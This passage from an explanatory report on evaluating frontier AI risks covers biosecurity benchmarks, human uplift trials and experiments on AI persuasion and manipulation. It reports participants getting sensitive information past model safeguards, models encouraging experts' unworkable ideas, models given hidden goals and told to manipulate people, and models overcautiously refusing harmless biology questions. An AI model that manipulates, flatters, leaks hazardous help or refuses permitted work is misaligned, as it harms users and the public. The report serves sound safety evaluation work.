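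Defenders of the newer benchmarks can reply that practical troubleshooting is much closer to laboratory skill than textbook knowledge is. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of wet-lab ability, especially tacit knowledge (know-how that people seldom write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. For their 60-question test, OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific looked for answers that a person would know only from trying the procedure or talking to specialists. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, partly because it is designed to test tacit knowledge.

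Some tacit knowledge is manual skill, which written tests can't measure. A cook can explain why a sauce splits, but a novice who has heard the explanation may still split one. Ho and Berg accept this but think that sceptics make too much of it. Not all tacit knowledge is physical, and virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Many people also already have access to a laboratory. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI similarly called physical access a barrier but not an absolute one.

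Some evidence also comes from outside the question sets. SecureBio's scientists gave GPT-5.5 a research aim and a description of some samples, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real, then-unpublished study. On a set of computer-based biology tasks, the model outperformed the median human expert, though it sometimes made elementary programming errors. These results make it harder to argue that models have merely learned to pass exams, but they don't show what a beginner could do with a model's advice. OpenAI acknowledges that wet-lab trials might change its conclusion about Astra.

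### Where the borders blur

OpenAI's High threshold depends on "meaningful" help to a "novice", without quantifying either term. A novice could be someone who left school at sixteen or a student halfway through a biology degree. OpenAI has referred to people with "minimal expertise", which suggests less education than the "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's threshold.

OpenAI uses expert scores as warning levels. For the virology test and the rewritten ProtocolQA questions, the level is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the 60-question test, it is the score of a panel of experts, using their most common answer to each question. To connect these levels to the threshold, OpenAI has to assume that a novice with an expert adviser would get meaningfully further, which is plausible but which the tests don't measure.

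OpenAI also has to decide how many tests a model must pass. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests for High, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. If OpenAI had required all four, Astra would have fallen short because of its ProtocolQA result. The wording of the threshold allows either rule.

The outcome named in the High threshold also varies slightly between system cards. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, described the threshold as helping a novice "to create severe biological harm", while the Astra card refers to creating "known severe threats". A person who makes a dangerous organism has created a threat, but it does not harm others until it gets out. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give such help, but applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

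Testing can narrow a topic further, as it does with chemistry. OpenAI puts biology and chemistry in one category but concentrates on biological tests and uses them as indicators for both. It does this on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe. That reason is based on danger rather than convenience, but it means a model's rating for chemical weapons depends largely on how much biology it knows.

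Many of the skills involved are useful to scientists as well as attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes ProtocolQA among its tests for dangerous capabilities. It also presents a test of whether the model can predict how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result, for purposes that include troubleshooting. Rosalind scored 63.2% on this second test, compared with 55.8% for the general model GPT-5.5, and here the higher score counts as evidence that it can help researchers. Both tests concern the ability to find out what is wrong with an experiment, and a benchmark can't show what a user wants that ability for.

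The same ambiguity affects safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that overcautious models made most of their errors on harmless questions close to dangerous knowledge. When Turner asked AI models to fact-check his review of biosecurity research, nearly all of them refused at some point, and he finished the checking by hand.

Lists of dangerous agents have a different weakness. They can't include an organism or protein that nobody has made yet, and OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 concern such novel threats. The topic's boundaries are therefore clearest for known pathogens and vague for the threats developers consider most severe.

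Peppin and colleagues recommended that researchers pay more attention to AI models built specifically for biology, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, and less to general-purpose ones. This would also have kept the topic narrow. But the distinction is becoming less clear. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that the company's general models matched or beat specialised ones on most of the computer tests it ran, although they were clearly weaker at predicting a complete protein structure. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed signs of attaching to five targets. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and select candidates. The work had obvious medical uses, and none of the question sets would have revealed the ability behind it.

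### Tests of discovery in the GPT-6.2 system card

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 adds several tests that go beyond what a model knows. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its descriptions of them. One test, Bio-Probe, measures whether a model can predict the result of an experiment. The model receives the background and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics that were not yet public, so the model could not have read the answers. This is an elegant way to avoid the problem of memorised answers, but the sample is very small. If each prediction were scored as right or wrong, the model's overall score would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points.

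EUREKA-Bench asks a model to invent a new computational method for a problem in biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI measures how accurate the method is on data the model hasn't seen and grades its originality separately. The company treats this as a proxy for the kind of scientific creativity that could lead to dangerous research nobody has anticipated. It calls both tests exploratory.

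The outside firm Sequitur Research tested how much laboratory work the model could carry out alone. In a simulated project with harmless organisms, which would take several weeks in reality, the model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance once a run had started. This covers far more of the work than a list of questions does. However, the simulation assumed an advanced and well-equipped laboratory, so it leaves out one of the main obstacles that sceptics point to. OpenAI also has not yet decided how far the model would have to get for the result to be worrying.

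OpenAI tested for new biological threats less formally. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without safeguards, in secure conditions, to see whether brief, open-ended prompts would draw out dangerous ideas. The experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and found that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything new.

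This is reassuring about the situation they tested, in which the experts played an attacker without specialist knowledge. But the Critical threshold also concerns help to an expert, who would ask better questions and recognise a promising answer. thezvi thought the model probably fell short of Critical, but he wasn't confident. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches that level, and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. It withheld the two experts' detailed findings because these could draw attention to harmful ideas, so outside scientists can't check how the experts reached their verdict.

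## Trials that measure uplift in people

Uplift trials test people using a model, unlike knowledge tests, which test the model alone. Results so far vary widely. On computer-based biology problems, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but in the largest laboratory trial, slightly fewer people finished the work with AI than without it.

### How an uplift trial works

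Researchers decide at random which participants get the model. If participants chose for themselves, the more able ones might choose the model more often, and the researchers would then mistake those participants' ability for an effect of the model. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly between the groups, more reliably when the groups are large.

The comparison group can use the internet but not AI. This restriction has become harder to enforce because search engines now show AI answers above their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, lists unsanctioned AI use in the comparison group among the main threats to a trial's result, along with model updates during the trial.

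Participants may write a plan that nobody carries out, or do real laboratory work with harmless material, as a proxy for making a weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the requirements for a good laboratory task. The task has to stay safe when beginners make mistakes, and it should resemble something an attacker would do. It should also be so hard that hardly anyone in the comparison group finishes it, because a task most people can do without AI leaves little room for uplift.

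Researchers also choose the main outcome before the trial starts, and ideally record it in a public register. A laboratory trial produces dozens of measurements, such as how many people finished each step and how long they took. If researchers chose the main outcome afterwards, they could nearly always find a measurement on which the AI group did better.

Most of the trials recruit novices, which suits thresholds such as OpenAI's High, while trials with experts bear on the higher ones.

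### Written plans

Participants in the early trials did only written work. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model dating from summer 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

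OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions than the public one. On a ten-point scale, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy with GPT-4, and the students' scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now so outdated that the trial is weak evidence about current models. But the experts seemed to gain more than the students, a possibility that has since become more important.

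Anthropic ran a plan-writing trial with novices before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but did not disclose the trial's scoring scale. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. They also criticise earlier uplift trials for extremely small samples, such as eight to ten people.

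A higher score does not necessarily mean that a plan would work. In a similar trial that Anthropic described in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must be right. A person who gets three right without AI and eight right with it improves her score by a factor of 2.7, but both plans would fail.

Gupta and colleagues tested an Amazon model before its release. One group planned an attack with the model from the start, a second used only public tools, and a third used public tools on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This allowed the researchers to distinguish help in creating a plan from help in improving an existing one. For the biological scenarios, they recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Specialists graded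 the plans without knowing who had used the model.

Some plans written with the model's help received ratings equal to expert instruction. But Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. This rule protects against false alarms, but a small trial can miss a real effect, so the verdict depends partly on the number of participants. The ratings are also partly guesses, because specialists estimated how likely each plan was to succeed and nobody can check those estimates by trying the plans out.

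### Computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this guesswork by giving novices eight sets of computer-based problems with known answers, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could consult several leading models of the time and compare the answers. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials.) Novices with AI also outscored experts working without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

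The effect is large, but it comes from few people. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person's results could be compared with their own rather than with those of someone more or less able. Still, ten people are a narrow sample of novices. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the two sets of longer tasks. Some participants in both groups had already worked on testing language models, so they probably knew better than most beginners how to question one.

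Other features of the trial may have hidden some of the uplift. In one of the long tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based, so the comparison group did not have to find it. The models also often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test, while the newest models of spring 2026 scored between 55% and 61% alone. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the novices had used older models. Still, Zhang and colleagues conclude that people did not make full use of the models they had.

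Nearly nine in ten participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information in spite of the models' safeguards.

### In the laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT, and the other five could use only the internet. All ten had to put a gene into harmless bacteria so that the bacteria made proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

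Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis confirmed the product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it. With groups this small, chance alone would give ChatGPT at least as large a first-attempt lead about one time in four. Specialists helped people who got stuck, so the figures don't show what the participants could have done alone.

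The observations were more useful than the count. In preparatory sessions, people used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The version used in the pilot gave such long answers that some people worked more slowly. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on how people use AI and where they go wrong, and should not expect a clear statistical result. This is reasonable advice for understanding uplift, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

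Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, set out to test for uplift statistically. They ran the trial for Active Site, a research non-profit. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. From June to August 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

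Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a low-risk virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and get cells to produce the virus. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three. There was also a warm-up task in pipetting and a final one in measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

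Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began. They later changed some pass marks, in one case after the laboratory work had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI. The people who assessed the samples didn't know this either.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

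| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% to 62.5%, P = 0.025). But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out, possibly for different reasons in the two groups. The result would also fail the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about cause and effect.

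Hong and colleagues then looked for smaller signs of progress. They divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps follow one another, and anyone who reaches a late step also counts as a success on the earlier ones. They also combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main outcome, but the most plausible reading of the data is that AI helps modestly.

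People who used AI more heavily were no more successful at cell culture. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show hand technique. During the trial, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

### What a null result leaves open

The result surprised specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what the trial would find. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for even higher rates of 40.4% and 18.8%.

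Because so few people succeeded, the trial had much less statistical power than they had intended. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that there are 76 people in each group, that people with only the internet succeed 6.6% of the time, and that people with AI succeed with probability p. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups varies by chance, is

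SE = √[(0.066 × 0.934 + p × (1 − p)) / 76]

At the usual 5% significance level, an observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For a trial to pass that mark four times out of five, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in total. If p is 22%, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points and the true difference is 15.4 points, which is 2.8 standard errors. So the trial would have had 80% power only if AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%, more than three times as high. (This is a rough calculation with the normal approximation, not a figure from Hong and colleagues. With a one-sided test, the kind they used, p would have to be about 20%.)

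Hong and colleagues' own estimates are similar. They put the trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds of success at about 36%. Doubling the odds would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. The trial therefore had an almost two-in-three chance of missing an effect that nearly doubled the number of successful novices.

The confidence interval for the main outcome leads to the same conclusion. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Four successes against five are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The forecasters' rates of 27% and 12% give a ratio of 2.25, which is also inside the interval, so although they clearly misjudged how hard the tasks were, they may not have been far wrong about how much AI helps.

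A trial with the same 80% power to detect a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would need about 320 people in each group by the same rough calculation. A very hard task leaves plenty of room for uplift, but when success is rare, researchers need many more people to measure a given ratio.

### Why AI did not help more

One explanation for the result is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily pass on. Another is that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a researcher who helped run the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

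In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reported on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines molecular cloning, the one task in which the AI group did worse. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection of 17 and a method for joining them. These choices require no manual skill, so a language model should be especially useful for them.

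Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) succeeded, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered the right pieces along with others, then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 41%, about twice the original figure.

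Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method, and 17 had the right approach but failed at the bench. Nearly half of the failures involved a wrong choice that better advice might have prevented.

The 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone, because the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed there too. SecureBio also has a public position on the question, which Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak had set out in October 2026 in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argued that laboratory inexperience is a weak protection, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial gives this view some support, because more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which Hong and colleagues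 had expected to be difficult for beginners. The low success rates in virus production are harder to reconcile with it.

The reanalysis suggests that newer models would provide more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This calculation is optimistic, and cloning is only one of the three core tasks. Researchers would have to test the newer models with new participants to find out whether the improvement carries over to the laboratory.

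Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from cold-war bioweapons programmes, told the Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Their ignorance now provides a protection against misuse, but that protection would weaken if models made fewer mistakes.

### Trials with experts

Experts are more likely than novices to notice bad advice, and they already have the manual skills that novices lack, so AI might help them get further even if it teaches them less. In 2025, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task as others who had only the internet. In 2026, it reported another trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with AI earned 64% of the available points, about 1.7 times the 37% earned by those without it, and the difference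 was statistically significant.

These trials again scored written work. The Hindustan Times reports that the experts worked much faster with Anthropic's models and wrote better protocols, but every protocol contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. In another exercise, biologists used Mythos to plan a catastrophic attack, and the assessors found flaws in even the best plans. When an expert proposed an idea that couldn't work, the model often encouraged it. So bad advice may sometimes mislead even specialists, though the scores suggest they gained more from the models than they lost.

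Uplift ratios from expert and novice trials can't be compared to see which group gained more, because the tasks, scoring and starting points differ.

No laboratory trial of expert uplift appears to have been published by spring 2026. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti helped lead the Active Site trial, explains that such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, dangerous skills need closer oversight, and success is hard to define for research that nobody has done before. Two specialists may disagree about whether a new idea is promising, whereas a novice's sample of a known virus can be checked against a specification.

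### Time, money and safety

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. By this comparison, a laboratory trial isn't unusually expensive. But a developer can reuse a question set, while each trial needs new participants and weeks of laboratory time. METR replies that most question sets now become too easy for models within months, so they also need replacing. It thinks the shortage of people who can run a trial well is a greater obstacle than the money.

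Finding the time is harder, because a developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and two of them became available to participants partway through. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. This wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back.

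Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to build on each trial. Researchers would find the points at which AI helped or misled people and turn them into automated tests for later models. The choice of DNA pieces in the Active Site trial is a good candidate because it has a known answer that many participants got wrong. Such a test couldn't show whether a person would follow the advice or carry it out properly.

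Safety limits what any trial can measure. Active Site needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee even for low-risk materials. It supplied the laboratory and everything in it, so participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a workplace. They also did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. A trial that had people make parts of a weapon would probably violate the treaty that bans biological weapons, according to the Hindustan Times. A harmless virus used as a substitute may also behave differently in the laboratory from a dangerous one.

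Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm each success would cause. An uplift trial can inform only the probability of success, and only for the stages it includes. They conclude that the evidence for biology is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

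Written plans are the easiest product of a trial to grade, because specialists can read them without a laboratory. But a good score on paper does not guarantee success in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to Active Site's participants, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold improvement on computer tasks among novices who used o3 and similar models, but in the laboratory Hong and colleagues could not detect any improvement in the main outcome. These results count against the idea that biological risk is easy to measure. Knowledge of biology is easy to test, but estimating the uplift that developers' thresholds refer to takes a long trial, and the estimate from the best one so far ranged from a large loss to more than a doubling.

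The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, were funding a large laboratory study of novices. This was probably the Active Site trial, since Hong and colleagues name both organisations as funders. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board and advised on the design, but neither had authority over it. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

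## Persuasion: measurable effects without an agreed limit

Researchers can test persuasion directly by letting a model argue with people and asking them what they think before and after, even though beliefs are private and people change their minds for many reasons. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on almost 77,000 participants, compared with 153 in the Active Site laboratory trial.

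### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. A control group either has no such conversation or chats with a model about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If both groups start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 61 while the control group ends at 51, the effect is 10 percentage points, not the 11 that researchers would get without a control group.

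Hackenburg and colleagues used this design with British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than when participants read a 200-word message it had written.

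The experiments also showed what makes a model persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and using information about the participant added only 0.4. Instructions made a larger difference, as models told to supply facts and evidence achieved 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used its predictions to choose each reply. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o, but added only about 0.6 points on average to the leading commercial models.

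This complicates testing before release. A developer that tests its model with a plain instruction will underestimate how persuasive a determined user could make it, and a rule that covers only the largest models would miss small ones trained to persuade.

### Models against expert persuaders

A shift of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled human would achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that make this comparison, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI model or a human, without being told which.

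The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Another group had come through a knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

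| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate comparison within one experiment, so the two figures in the last row add up to slightly more than those in the other rows. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

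The AI seems to have won because it wrote faster. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also closely predicted how persuasive it was, for both humans and AI. The AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, where it can't deliver words as quickly.

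Participants give up nothing when they report an opinion on a scale, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is rough because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain (11.3 to 18.1).

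These studies measure how a model affects the person it is talking to. They are not uplift trials in the strict sense, because no one compared a propagandist who had a model with one who did not. The comparison with canvassers comes closest, since it suggests what an organisation could gain by replacing its staff with a model.

### Telling manipulation from honest argument

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set out to measure manipulation specifically. They define it as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They distinguish it from rational persuasion, which relies on evidence and openly stated aims.

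The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. In one group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. In a second, it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

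The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health. In the investment task, people who talked to it were more likely to change their minds and to stake their bonus than people who read the cards. In the health task, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already leaned towards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made it dull on medical subjects, or that the health cards, which people took for reviews by other users, were unusually convincing. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't assume a result from one country holds in another.

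The researchers had another AI model look for eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions were often equally successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and disparaging other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. Still, a developer can't rely on the number of manipulative replies to measure their effect.

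A large effect also doesn't show that a model has manipulated anyone. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it records every change of mind, however the model caused it. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which suggested that persuasive power and dishonesty might rise together. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), however, made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy check. It still changed people's minds, though less when it disclosed that it was trying to persuade them.

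In the 2026 experiments, participants' judgments of whether their partner had lied were almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05). A model that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory could get the same score as one that talks someone into it, and asking the participants would not reliably distinguish the two.

### From a shift in opinion to harm

A persuasion score is also weak evidence of what people will do. Among a hundred people, the average on an agreement scale rises by two points if everyone moves from 70 to 72, which changes nobody's side, or if two people switch sides by moving from 0 to 100 and the rest stay put.

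Suppose, generously, that a study finds the second pattern, so that a conversation with a model moves two in every hundred participants from No to Yes. A country with 20 million voters is about to hold a referendum, which No would otherwise win by 100,000 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so Yes needs just over 50,000 switches to win. The number of switches is

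people reached × 0.02 × share of the effect left on polling day

The table applies this to four invented campaigns.

| Campaign for Yes | People reached | Effect left on polling day | Net votes switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ten months before the vote | 200,000 | 14% | 560 |
| Large, one month before | 10 million | 40% | 80,000 |
| Large, the day before | 10 million | 100% | 200,000 |
| Large, the day before, while an equally persuasive No campaign reaches 9 million | 10 million | 100% | 20,000 |

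The same study result is consistent with a negligible effect and with one that reverses a referendum. Of the four campaigns, only the second and third change the outcome.

Researchers have begun to measure how quickly effects fade, and the percentages in the table are close to their findings. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their first three 2026 experiments, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating to the charity, about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. Nobody yet knows whether repeated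 conversations would sustain the effect, which matters because many people talk to chatbots every week.

Reach is harder to study before a model's release because it depends on what campaigners, platforms and the public do later. Participants in these experiments chose to take part and earned about £12 an hour. The median conversation in the 2026 policy experiments lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long talking to a stranger's political chatbot without being paid, and those who did might already be sympathetic. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness does. If so, a developer that measures only persuasiveness misses the more important quantity. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, so a developer that politically biased its own chatbot would have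 no trouble reaching them.

Even if we could count every vote a model changed, we would not know how much harm it had done. Campaigners try to change votes all the time, and much of what they say is selective or misleading. A model that replaced a dishonest leaflet with an accurate conversation might leave voters better informed. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a large one, or it could give more power to whoever can afford the best model. Hackenburg and colleagues consider all these outcomes possible.

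There is also disagreement about whether manipulation must have a bad result to count as harm. Akbulut and colleagues regard it as harmful in itself, because it doesn't respect a person's ability to decide. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to.

### Two attempts at a threshold

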